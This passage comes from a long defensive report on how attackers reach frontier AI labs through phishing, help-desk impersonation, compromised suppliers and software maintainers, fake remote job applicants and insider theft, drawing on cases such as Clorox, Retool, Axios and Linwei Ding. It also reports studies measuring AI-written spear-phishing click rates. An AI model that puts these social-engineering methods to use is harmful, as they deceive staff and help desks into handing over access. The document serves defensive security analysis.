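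TA419's targets specialised in subjects such as AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. According to Stan, Proofpoint took this as a sign that TA419 wanted to know how the US makes policy, not to steal technology. Jones (2026) describes the same aim in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*. The group's history supports that reading. Since at least April 2025 it had pursued people connected to think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan, with an interest in defence, energy and foreign policy.

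The case still matters to labs for two reasons. First, an outsider can use a lab employee's name without touching the lab's systems, so the lab may learn of it only if a recipient checks. Second, policy experts correspond with people inside labs. An attacker who controlled an expert's account could read those conversations and continue them from a genuine address, and the lab employee would have little reason for suspicion. There is no public evidence that TA419 tried this.

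### Experiments with AI-written phishing

SweetSpecter and TA419 each wrote to a few carefully chosen people. Language models could let attackers give hundreds of people the same attention. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that overlapped with known hacking groups and used ChatGPT to support phishing. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Several experiments have measured how well such messages work, but none tested them on lab staff.

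The two earliest experiments come from overlapping teams. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of phishing email, sent to 112 people: generic emails, emails written by GPT, emails that followed an expert method for making a message credible and relevant, and emails that combined GPT with that method. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 people with a tool that searched the web for information about each target, then wrote and sent a personal email. In both experiments, the click rate is the share of recipients who opened the link.

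| Type of email | Click rate, 2023 | Click rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Human expert method | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

Within about a year, AI emails had gone from clearly worse than the experts' to about as good. But each group in the 2024 experiment had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54 percent has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, whereas the AI tailored each email to its recipient. Experts who tailored their emails might have beaten the AI.

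However, tailoring by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target when they tried it on four targets. The AI did the same work for about four cents, and the information it found was accurate and useful for 88 percent of participants. The change in cost is therefore better established than any change in persuasiveness. The models in the experiment are more than two years old, so its click rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

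The volunteers resembled lab researchers in some ways. The team recruited them in and around universities, and 28 percent worked or studied in technology and computer science. But they had signed up for a study, described their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a relevant message from a stranger would not have surprised them. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up, and some of the rest may never have seen the email.

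*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a much larger experiment with a similar result. In a study of 9,000 people at a university, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the institution worked as well as ones by communications professionals. A lab would face something close to this if an attacker had already taken over one employee's account.

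Less personal emails drew far fewer clicks from a different group. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers (11 percent) clicked. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. This result and the 54 percent in the earlier experiment show that AI phishing has no single success rate. The rate depends on who receives the message, how well it fits them and what they are expecting.

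Other researchers avoid attacking people. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written phishing emails and another rated real ones, mainly for how suspicious they seemed. The researchers thought it was ethically too risky to test such emails on the people they were written for. Such ratings can show that a message looks convincing, but not how many people would fall for it at work.

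Language models can also help defenders. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 15 percent. A more basic problem, according to Heiding and Lermen, is that a malicious message and an honest one can have exactly the same text. For example, TA419's opening invitations would have been unremarkable if the person named as the sender had written them.

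### What a click does not prove

A click shows that a message was convincing enough for someone to open a link, but not that they would have typed a password, approved a login or installed a program.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests that a US university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020, before language models could write such emails. Recipients clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails. In the tests that asked for credentials, recipients gave them up 3 percent of the time. That is very roughly one set of credentials for every four clicks, because the click rate also includes tests that didn't ask for credentials.

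Even a stolen login may be of little use to an attacker if the account has no access to anything sensitive. But click rates from a single email can understate the danger of a patient attacker, who can write again after a failure or spend weeks building trust before sending a link. None of the email experiments tested that approach.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose an attacker writes to 200 people at a lab, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of falling for the message. The 2 percent figure is an assumption, though it is not far from the 3 percent who gave up credentials at the university. The chance that all 200 resist is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent, so the chance that at least one person does not is about 98 percent.

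Better training would not reduce this risk much. If it halved each person's chance of being deceived to 1 percent, the attacker would still have an 87 percent chance of deceiving someone. To get that figure below 5 percent, each person would have to fall for fewer than one in about 3,900 such messages.

The calculation assumes that each of the 200 people falls for the message independently of the others, which is doubtful because colleagues share the same defences. A mail filter that recognises a campaign may stop every copy, as OpenAI's did for corporate inboxes. If one employee reports a message, the security team can warn everyone else. Suppose the filter stops half of all campaigns, and in the other half each person has a 4 percent chance of falling for the message. Each person's average chance is still 2 percent, but the chance that the attacker deceives at least one person drops from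 98 percent to about 50 percent.

Staff also differ in how easily they fall for phishing. At the university, people who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. These differences barely change the chance that at least one employee falls for an attack. If 20 of the 200 employees had an 11 percent chance each and the other 180 had 1 percent, the average would still be 2 percent and the overall chance would still be about 98 percent. But a lab could reduce its risk considerably by giving those 20 people extra protection, if it knew who they were.

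Writing to 200 people also makes discovery more likely. University staff reported 5.6 percent of the test emails as suspicious. At that rate, again assuming independence, 200 emails would almost certainly lead to at least one report, while ten would more likely than not lead to none. If each email has a 2 percent chance of deceiving its recipient, ten emails have an 18 percent chance of deceiving at least one person. If careful research raised the chance per person to 20 percent, that figure would be 89 percent. A spy who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has reason to pick a few people and study them closely, and SweetSpecter and TA419 each wrote to fewer than ten people.

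## Help desks, suppliers and software maintainers as ways in

A security key defeats a fake login page, but people lose keys, break phones and forget passwords, so a company needs a way to let them back in. Often they phone a help desk, where an agent can reset the password and register a new device for MFA. An attacker who persuades the agent gets a working login without contacting the employee who owns the account. An AI developer's help desk agents may work for another company, and outsiders may also store its customer records or write the free software in its products. Attackers have reached both OpenAI and Google through outsiders or outside services.

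### Why account recovery is a weak point

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a login to include something a thief should not have, such as the employee's phone. A caller who claims to have lost their phone is asking the help desk to waive that requirement, so the agent has to use a weaker check, usually questions about the employee. An attacker can look up many of the answers. If the agent then registers the attacker's device, the login system treats the attacker as the employee from then on. A security key protects against this no better than a text-message code, because the agent can replace either.

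CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency and its partners updated in July 2025, describes how one criminal group uses help desks to get into employees' accounts. The group looks for employees with wide access and collects personal details about them from social media, leaked databases and commercial directories. It spreads its approach over several calls, so a help desk agent who takes only one sees little of the pattern. It first calls only to learn what the help desk requires for a reset. In further calls to the desk and to employees, it gathers the answers for one particular person. It then asks the desk to reset that person's password or move their MFA to a new device.

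An attacker who is refused by one help desk agent can call back and try another. As with phishing emails sent to many employees, only one attempt has to succeed. A help desk can make this harder by recording refused requests and showing them to the next agent.

Scattered Spider is after money, but someone stealing from a lab could use the same methods once inside. According to CISA, the group's members copy source code and code-signing certificates, and they search the victim's chat and email for signs that anyone has noticed them. They often join the calls where staff plan the response.

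### What Clorox says happened on its help line

Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household products, had paid the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk for more than a decade. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* recounts a series of calls to the desk on 11 August 2023, as Clorox described them in a lawsuit filed in July 2025. A caller posing as an employee asked for a new password for Okta, the service that staff used to log in. The agent wanted the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller claimed not to have the password for that either, and the agent reset both. When the caller then complained that MFA was not working, the agent reset that too.

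In further calls the same day, the desk reset the MFA and the Okta login a second time and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox says that no agent checked who was calling and that nobody sent the emails that should have told the employee and their manager about the reset.

The attacker used the account to study the network and pick out a second employee, in IT security. Two more calls got MFA reset on that person's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million. About $50 million of that was for repairs and the rest came from products it could not ship, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Clorox has recovered $100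 million from insurers.

This is Clorox's version. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, told reporters that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts. The dispute is still open, as a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, 2026).

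Clorox's rules might not have stopped a well-prepared caller. Agents were supposed to use a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the employee's username and manager's name. A username is often a form of the person's name, and LinkedIn may show who their manager is. At an AI lab, the author list of a paper could be enough for a good guess. The emails that Clorox says nobody sent look like a more useful precaution, since they would have alerted the real employee to the password change.

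### MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer

A month after the Clorox calls, criminals broke into MGM Resorts, which owns many of the largest casinos in Las Vegas. CBS News' *Criminal exploits of Scattered Spider earn respect of Russian ransomware hackers* describes how the attackers chose an employee and researched him on LinkedIn and in criminal marketplaces. One of them then called the help desk in his name and got his password reset. The group released ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays. Slot machines, room keys and booking systems stopped working at a dozen hotels. MGM refused to pay the $30 million the attackers demanded.

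In a filing to US regulators, MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the disruption had reduced its earnings by about $100 million. It also reported separate costs of less than $10 million for consultants, lawyers and other advisers. The attackers also took customers' personal details, including some passport and Social Security numbers. MGM did not explain in the filing how the attackers got in, so the account of the phone call comes from the reporting alone.

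Attackers broke into the systems of Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. They used someone's real details rather than simply ringing up and asking for a password. They stole customer data and deployed ransomware. The company stopped taking online orders for clothing and homeware for more than six weeks, and estimated that it lost about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings.

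News reports said the impostors had deceived an IT help desk. Tata Consultancy Services, which ran help-desk services for the retailer, said none of its systems or users had been compromised. That could be true even if the reports are right, because a help-desk agent can give an impostor a client's login without anyone breaking into the agent's own company. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that British police had arrested two men suspected of involvement in the attacks on Marks and Spencer and two other retailers, and that sources close to the investigation alleged that one of them had links to the group behind the casino attacks.

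The sums mostly measure the cost of shops, hotels and factories shutting down, so they are a poor guide to what a lab would lose. Someone copying research documents would try to keep everything running. The speed of the Clorox attack is more relevant. If the company's account is right, a caller who started with no login had a privileged one the same day. Clorox noticed within hours, but an intruder who locked no files and opened only the documents the impersonated employee normally read might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

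### Retool and the caller who knew the office

In August 2023, an attacker posed as the help desk at Retool, which sells a tool for building a company's internal software. According to Retool, several employees received text messages that seemed to come from the IT team, about an account problem that could affect their health insurance. One employee followed a link in the message and logged in on a fake page that also collected an MFA code.

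The attacker then phoned that employee, posing as IT staff. Retool said the caller had cloned a real colleague's voice and was familiar with the office floor plan, co-workers and internal procedures. The employee grew suspicious during the call but still gave the caller one more code, which let the attacker add a device to the employee's Okta account. From there the attacker opened the employee's Google account. The app that generated the employee's login codes had been saving copies of them there, which gave the attacker the second login factor for several other accounts.

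The attacker reached Retool's internal administration tools and took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency business. One of them, Fortress Trust, reportedly lost nearly $15 million.

The cloned voice is plausible, but Retool released no audio for others to examine. The caller's knowledge of the office may have mattered as much as the voice. The stolen money belonged to a customer whose staff had no part in the call. An AI lab that gives its data to a supplier can likewise be harmed when an attacker deceives the supplier's staff.

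### Suppliers that hold an AI developer's data

In June 2025, Google had some business records stolen from a database hosted by Salesforce, an American software company. Firms use these databases to keep notes on their customers. A criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6040 had been phoning employees of many companies, posing as IT support and persuading them to connect an app to their employer's Salesforce database. The app then copied the records. MFA offers little protection against this, because the employee logs in properly and approves the connection, much as a victim of device-code phishing does.

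Google's researchers published a warning about the group that month. In August, Google added that one of its own Salesforce databases was also affected. The records held contact details and notes for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which were already public, and Google said it cut off access after a short time. It did not describe the call. Google is the parent of Google DeepMind, but nothing it disclosed suggests that the attackers reached AI research or were looking for it.

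OpenAI used software from Mixpanel, an analytics company, to see how people used the website for its API, the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models. In November 2025 attackers sent phishing text messages to Mixpanel's staff, got into part of its systems and exported a data set containing the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some API customers. OpenAI said the attackers had not obtained passwords, API keys, payment details or the content of anyone's requests, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

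Attackers can still use such a list to deceive the people on it, who have OpenAI accounts and are therefore likely to believe a false message about them. OpenAI warned the affected customers to expect such messages. It could not have prevented the theft by training its own staff, because the messages that led to the theft went to another company's employees.

Suppliers of training data may have more sensitive information, such as which skills a lab is trying to teach its next model. In spring 2026 one of them, Mercor, confirmed a breach, and an extortion group claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data. Meta paused its work with the company, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attackers got in through a security tool that other criminals had tampered with, and the published account doesn't mention any employee being deceived. The breach still shows that a supplier's information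 about AI developers can make it worth attacking.

### How a fake meeting reached OpenAI

Almost all modern software relies on free components that volunteers maintain. Axios, which programs use to exchange data over the internet, is one of the most popular, with around 100 million downloads a week. Anyone who can publish a new version can get code onto a vast number of computers. In March 2026, only a few maintainers could do this, and Jason Saayman was the main one.

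According to Saayman's account, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, the first contact came about two weeks before the attack. Someone posed as the founder of a real company, copying the founder's likeness and the company's branding, and invited him to a Slack group-chat workspace with the company's name and logo. The workspace had channels full of the company's LinkedIn posts, and profiles of apparent staff and other open-source maintainers. Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams video meeting with what seemed to be several participants. During the meeting, a message said that something on his computer was out of date. He thought the problem was with Teams and installed the update, which gave the attackers remote control of his machine.

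The attackers used his credentials to publish two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March. Each pulled in a small extra package that installed a similar remote-control program on any computer that downloaded it. The first went up at 00:21 UTC. Developers noticed within the hour and posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Datadog Security Labs reported that a second maintainer tried to revoke the account's access but couldn't, because it had higher permissions than his own. He contacted npm, the service that distributes the package, and npm removed both versions by 03:15.

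At its usual rate, Axios would have been downloaded about 1.7 million times in those three hours, though many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions. Nobody knows how many computers ran the malicious code. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) cites one security firm that found evidence of compromise on 135 machines.

Saayman had MFA switched on, and at first he could not explain how the attackers had got past it. According to Datadog Security Labs, he wondered whether they had used a recovery code. But the program on his computer could take the session tokens and publishing credentials stored there, so the attackers did not need to pass a login check.

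In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Google researchers Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea that mainly seeks money and that Google has tracked for years. The malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and the attackers' servers overlapped with the group's earlier ones.

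Several other maintainers refused when attackers approached them in much the same way. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Pelle Wessman, who helps to maintain the testing tool Mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast. The fake recording site displayed an error and offered him an app to fix it. When he would not run the app, the attackers asked him to type in a command instead. He refused again, and they deleted their messages and broke off contact. Jean Burellier, who works on the widely used Node.js software, declined a similar update and suggested meeting another time. The attackers removed him from their Slack workspace. Both men had accepted the false identity, or at least gone along with it as far as the call, but refusing to run the attackers' software or commands protected them.

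The systems that downloaded the poisoned Axios included an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps, such as the ChatGPT desktop app. Signing attaches a digital certificate that shows a Mac the app comes from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the process had access to that certificate when it ran the malicious code. A thief with the certificate could have made a malicious program look like an OpenAI product.

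OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process loaded the certificate and ran the code. It still treated the certificate as stolen. It stopped new apps from getting Apple's approval under the old certificate, issued a replacement, and gave customers about a month to update before it would revoke the old one on 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had stolen user data or intellectual property or altered its software. This is the company's own finding, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

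The underlying mistake was OpenAI's configuration of the process, which accepted a component under a label that can point to new code at any time and set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day waiting period would have kept the malicious version out, since npm removed it within three hours.

OpenAI does not appear to have been the chosen target. The attackers picked Saayman, whose package reached a large part of the software industry, and OpenAI was one of many organisations that happened to download it in those hours. SecurityWeek notes that the group is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. No published account suggests that the group contacted anyone at OpenAI or knew that its code had run there. The case shows that deceiving a volunteer can put hostile code inside a frontier lab, but the public record contains no example of anyone having tried to do this to a lab on purpose.

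Six weeks later OpenAI reported a second such incident. According to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malicious code in another free library reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories they could open. The repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. After the Axios incident, the company had begun to enforce a waiting period for new packages, but the change had not yet reached those two devices. OpenAI mentions no deception in this case, but the incident shows that the lab was still exposed to a weakness it had just learned about and was working to fix.

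### A counterfeit company page

A security researcher gained access to a company's private AI models without first contacting its staff or tampering with software, as the attackers above had to. In a test on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, he registered an organisation account under the company's name. The site did not verify that he belonged to the company. Employees came across the page, assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the page's owner, the researcher could read and change everything they put there.

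To show what a criminal could have done next, he hid a remote-control program in one of the models and put the altered copy back. The model still worked normally, so its users had little reason to suspect anything. But loading it gave him access to the computer it ran on, where he could look for passwords and keys.

This is the only case in the section in which staff handed over model weights. A frontier lab's main models are not necessarily exposed in this way, because an engineer would have to move them out of guarded storage on purpose. Smaller experimental models, data sets and test results are more likely to end up on an outside site, and some of them could reveal how a lab trains its models. The usual advice to distrust unexpected messages would not have protected these employees, because they found the fake page themselves.

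### Trust outside the payroll

A lab can vet its own staff, train them and require them to use security keys. It has less influence over a contracted help desk. It can write the desk's rules for resets but may not hear the calls. Clorox met weekly with its help desk's managers and, if its account is right, still did not know that agents were ignoring the procedure. A lab's control over an analytics supplier is mostly limited to deciding what data to send and whether to renew the contract. It usually has no contract with the maintainer of a free software library.

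These routes have done only modest known damage to AI developers. Attackers obtained contact details from Google's Salesforce database and from Mixpanel, and could have obtained a signing certificate through Axios. None of the companies involved has reported losing frontier model weights or research secrets. But the identified attackers wanted money and targeted many companies. A state that wanted one lab's research could study that lab's suppliers and choose the one with the most useful access.

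A lab has most control over how much harm an outsider's mistake can do. A minimum age for new packages would have made Saayman's error harmless to OpenAI. At Clorox, denying the help desk the power to reset MFA for IT security staff would have stopped it from doing so for a caller. Stronger recovery procedures also limit harm, and they are more useful than another warning to be vigilant, because the lab cannot warn people it has never met and will seldom learn that one of them, like Wessman, has just turned an attacker away.

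## Fake applicants and recruited or pressured staff

A lab gives its employees laptops and logins, so they don't need to fool its help desk to get access. An outsider can get this access by applying for a job under a false identity, or by recruiting or coercing someone the lab already employs. Some employees also steal secrets on their own initiative. The best-documented theft of AI secrets, by the Google engineer Linwei Ding, seems to have been of this kind. His case is therefore weak evidence of how spies recruit insiders, though it is good evidence of how an insider gets files past a company's controls.

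### How impostors get remote jobs

North Korea runs the largest known operation of this kind. US officials say it has thousands of IT workers, mostly in China and Russia, who take remote jobs at foreign companies and pass most of their wages to the state.

To pass a background check, the worker uses the name and Social Security number of a real American. The check confirms that this person exists and has no criminal record, but not that the applicant is that person. For the interview, he can alter his face with live face-swapping software or have someone else sit in for him. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in 2025 that a colleague with no experience took about 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer to create a false face for live interviews.

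Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to write CVs, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some seemed unable to write code or professional English without it.

Once hired, the worker must appear to be in the United States. He asks the employer to send his work laptop to a paid accomplice there, who connects it to the internet and lets him control it from abroad. The employer then sees logins from an ordinary American home. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm.

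KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other firms' staff to recognise social engineering, hired one of these workers in 2024 for its internal AI team. By its own account, it held four video interviews and ran a background check, which came back clean because the stolen identity was real. The photograph on the application was a stock picture altered with AI, and the man on the calls matched it. As soon as he received his laptop, it began loading malware. The security team noticed this through monitoring software on the evening of 15 July and cut off the machine within about 25 minutes. When they contacted him, he said he was trying to fix a slow router. KnowBe4 says he obtained no data, partly because it gives new employees very little access.

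Court records show that Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona and helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Most of these workers want a salary, but some also steal data. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had copied employers' source code and threatened to publish it unless they were paid. In a case announced that June, prosecutors alleged that a worker abroad had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

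The evidence of attempts on frontier labs is much thinner. According to Constantin, Anthropic told US regulators before its shares began trading in November 2026 that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by applicants with false identities. Anthropic was reporting past attempts, whereas many of the risks companies list in such filings are hypothetical and included partly to protect against lawsuits. The statement doesn't identify the applicants or reveal whether any of them got a job.

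A frontier lab is probably a harder target for this scheme than most of Chapman's victims. Many of its research jobs require regular attendance at an office, and an applicant usually has to discuss technical work with several future colleagues. The lab is more vulnerable through remote contractors, especially when another company hires them. Requiring new staff to collect their laptops in person would defeat the use of a domestic host. It would not stop a spy who applies under his real name with a genuine degree, an approach that a state willing to wait several years might prefer.

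### How outsiders recruit staff

Recruiters usually build a relationship before asking for secrets. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the former FBI operative Eric O'Neill describes approaches that start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive work, and encouragement to keep things secret. By the time a security officer objects, the target may be too attached to the recruiter to listen.

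Professional networks make it easy to find people to approach. The head of MI5, the British security service, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly contacted more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, advertised jobs through a fake consulting firm. He received more than 400 CVs, about 90 percent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He also paid people he had met online to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia, and passed the reports to Chinese intelligence. The insiders who believed him thought they were doing freelance work.

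Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, used a similar approach on an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. In 2017 a Chinese university invited the engineer to give a talk and paid him a fee and his travel costs. Xu met him there under a false name. Over the following months Xu moved from general questions to technical specifications, and then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By that time GE and the FBI knew of the contact and were guiding the engineer's replies. Police arrested Xu in Belgium in 2018, when he travelled to meet the engineer, and a US judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An invitation to speak would be just as ordinary for an AI researcher, and a lab might not hear about the visit unless it asked staff to report such trips.

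Attackers can also exploit a romantic relationship. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his position as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. US officials reportedly believe that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, but this is unproven. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think she obtained company secrets. Although Nvidia supplies the labs and is not one itself, recruiters have as much reason to approach a chief executive as an engineer.

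Coercion is harder to document, since someone who gives in to a threat against their family has good reason to stay silent. Western officials have long warned that authoritarian states put pressure on citizens abroad through relatives at home. At a trial in Brooklyn in 2023, prosecutors showed that agents working for China had brought a man's elderly father from China to New Jersey to persuade the son to return. The agents were after the son, who was wanted in China, rather than an employer's secrets, but the same kind of threat could work on a researcher with access to model weights. Anthropic warns in its filing that states and competitors could put pressure on its staff, but no public case shows this happening at a lab.

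### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

The closest public case to recruitment at a frontier lab is the prosecution of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025 who is accused of bugging an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, two days after someone installed it. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but cameras filmed him near it on several dates.

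Prosecutors point to Alfozan's contacts with Saudi Arabia, his home country. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes messages in which a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, and the FBI arrested him three days before the flight.

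These messages describe a job offer, and in the published extracts no one asks Alfozan to record a meeting. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors reply that they are still investigating. He is charged only with attempting to intercept conversations. Soon after the arrest, OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

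Even if the jury accepts that Alfozan planted the device, it is unclear whether an outsider recruited him or he acted alone, perhaps to make himself more valuable to a new employer. On 24 November, a magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

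### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers. Evidence at his trial showed that he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents described the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. They would have helped someone build the machines needed to train models, but contained no model weights.

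His method needed little skill. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network. This got the material past the company's checks on data leaving the network, probably because the PDFs no longer resembled the original files.

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. The following year, without telling Google, he founded a company in Shanghai and became its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. The copying began before the first job offer that prosecutors described, which suggests that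 nobody had to persuade him to steal, though prosecutors may not have known of every earlier contact.

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. Google learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It then locked his laptop, searched its records of his network activity and found the uploads from the previous year.

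Several controls failed to catch him. The checks on outgoing data did not detect the copied text, and nobody questioned nearly a year of uploads to a personal account. A colleague scanned his badge at a US office while he was in China, so the badge system recorded him as present. The first inquiry ended once he signed a promise, although a search of older records would have exposed the main theft while he was still an employee.

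In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company, a Beijing investment firm that runs programmes for start-ups, and three related funds.

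Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding in court, but it reflects poorly on Google's controls. If a disorganised thief could copy documents for eleven months, an employee trained by an intelligence service might have continued for longer. Google may well have tightened its controls since 2023, so the case is a poor measure of how well they work now.

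### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files on 25 July, shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, the company claims that he deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying, and that a routine security review exposed it after he had left. xAI also says he confessed in a handwritten note, with his criminal defence lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing.

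In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also required him to hand over his devices and passwords. His lawyers objected that some of these requirements might force him to incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation. The suit against him was still open in June 2026.

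xAI had also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tried to get secrets from Li while recruiting him. Lin dismissed that case for good on 15 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, and that asking candidates about past work is routine. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

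Under the surviving allegations, Li decided alone to take the files, so the case is not evidence of recruitment by deception. But Lin's point about interviews also explains why a fake recruiter would be hard to spot. A researcher expects to describe what they have built and which problems they solved, and may say more than they should to impress the interviewer. An impostor could then politely reject the researcher, who would not know they had given anything away.

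### Former intelligence officers at the labs

The Financial Times reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its staff. According to Constantin's summary of that report, OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its advanced AI researchers.

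Hiring figures from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs show the same trend. According to Ma, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22 in a year. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

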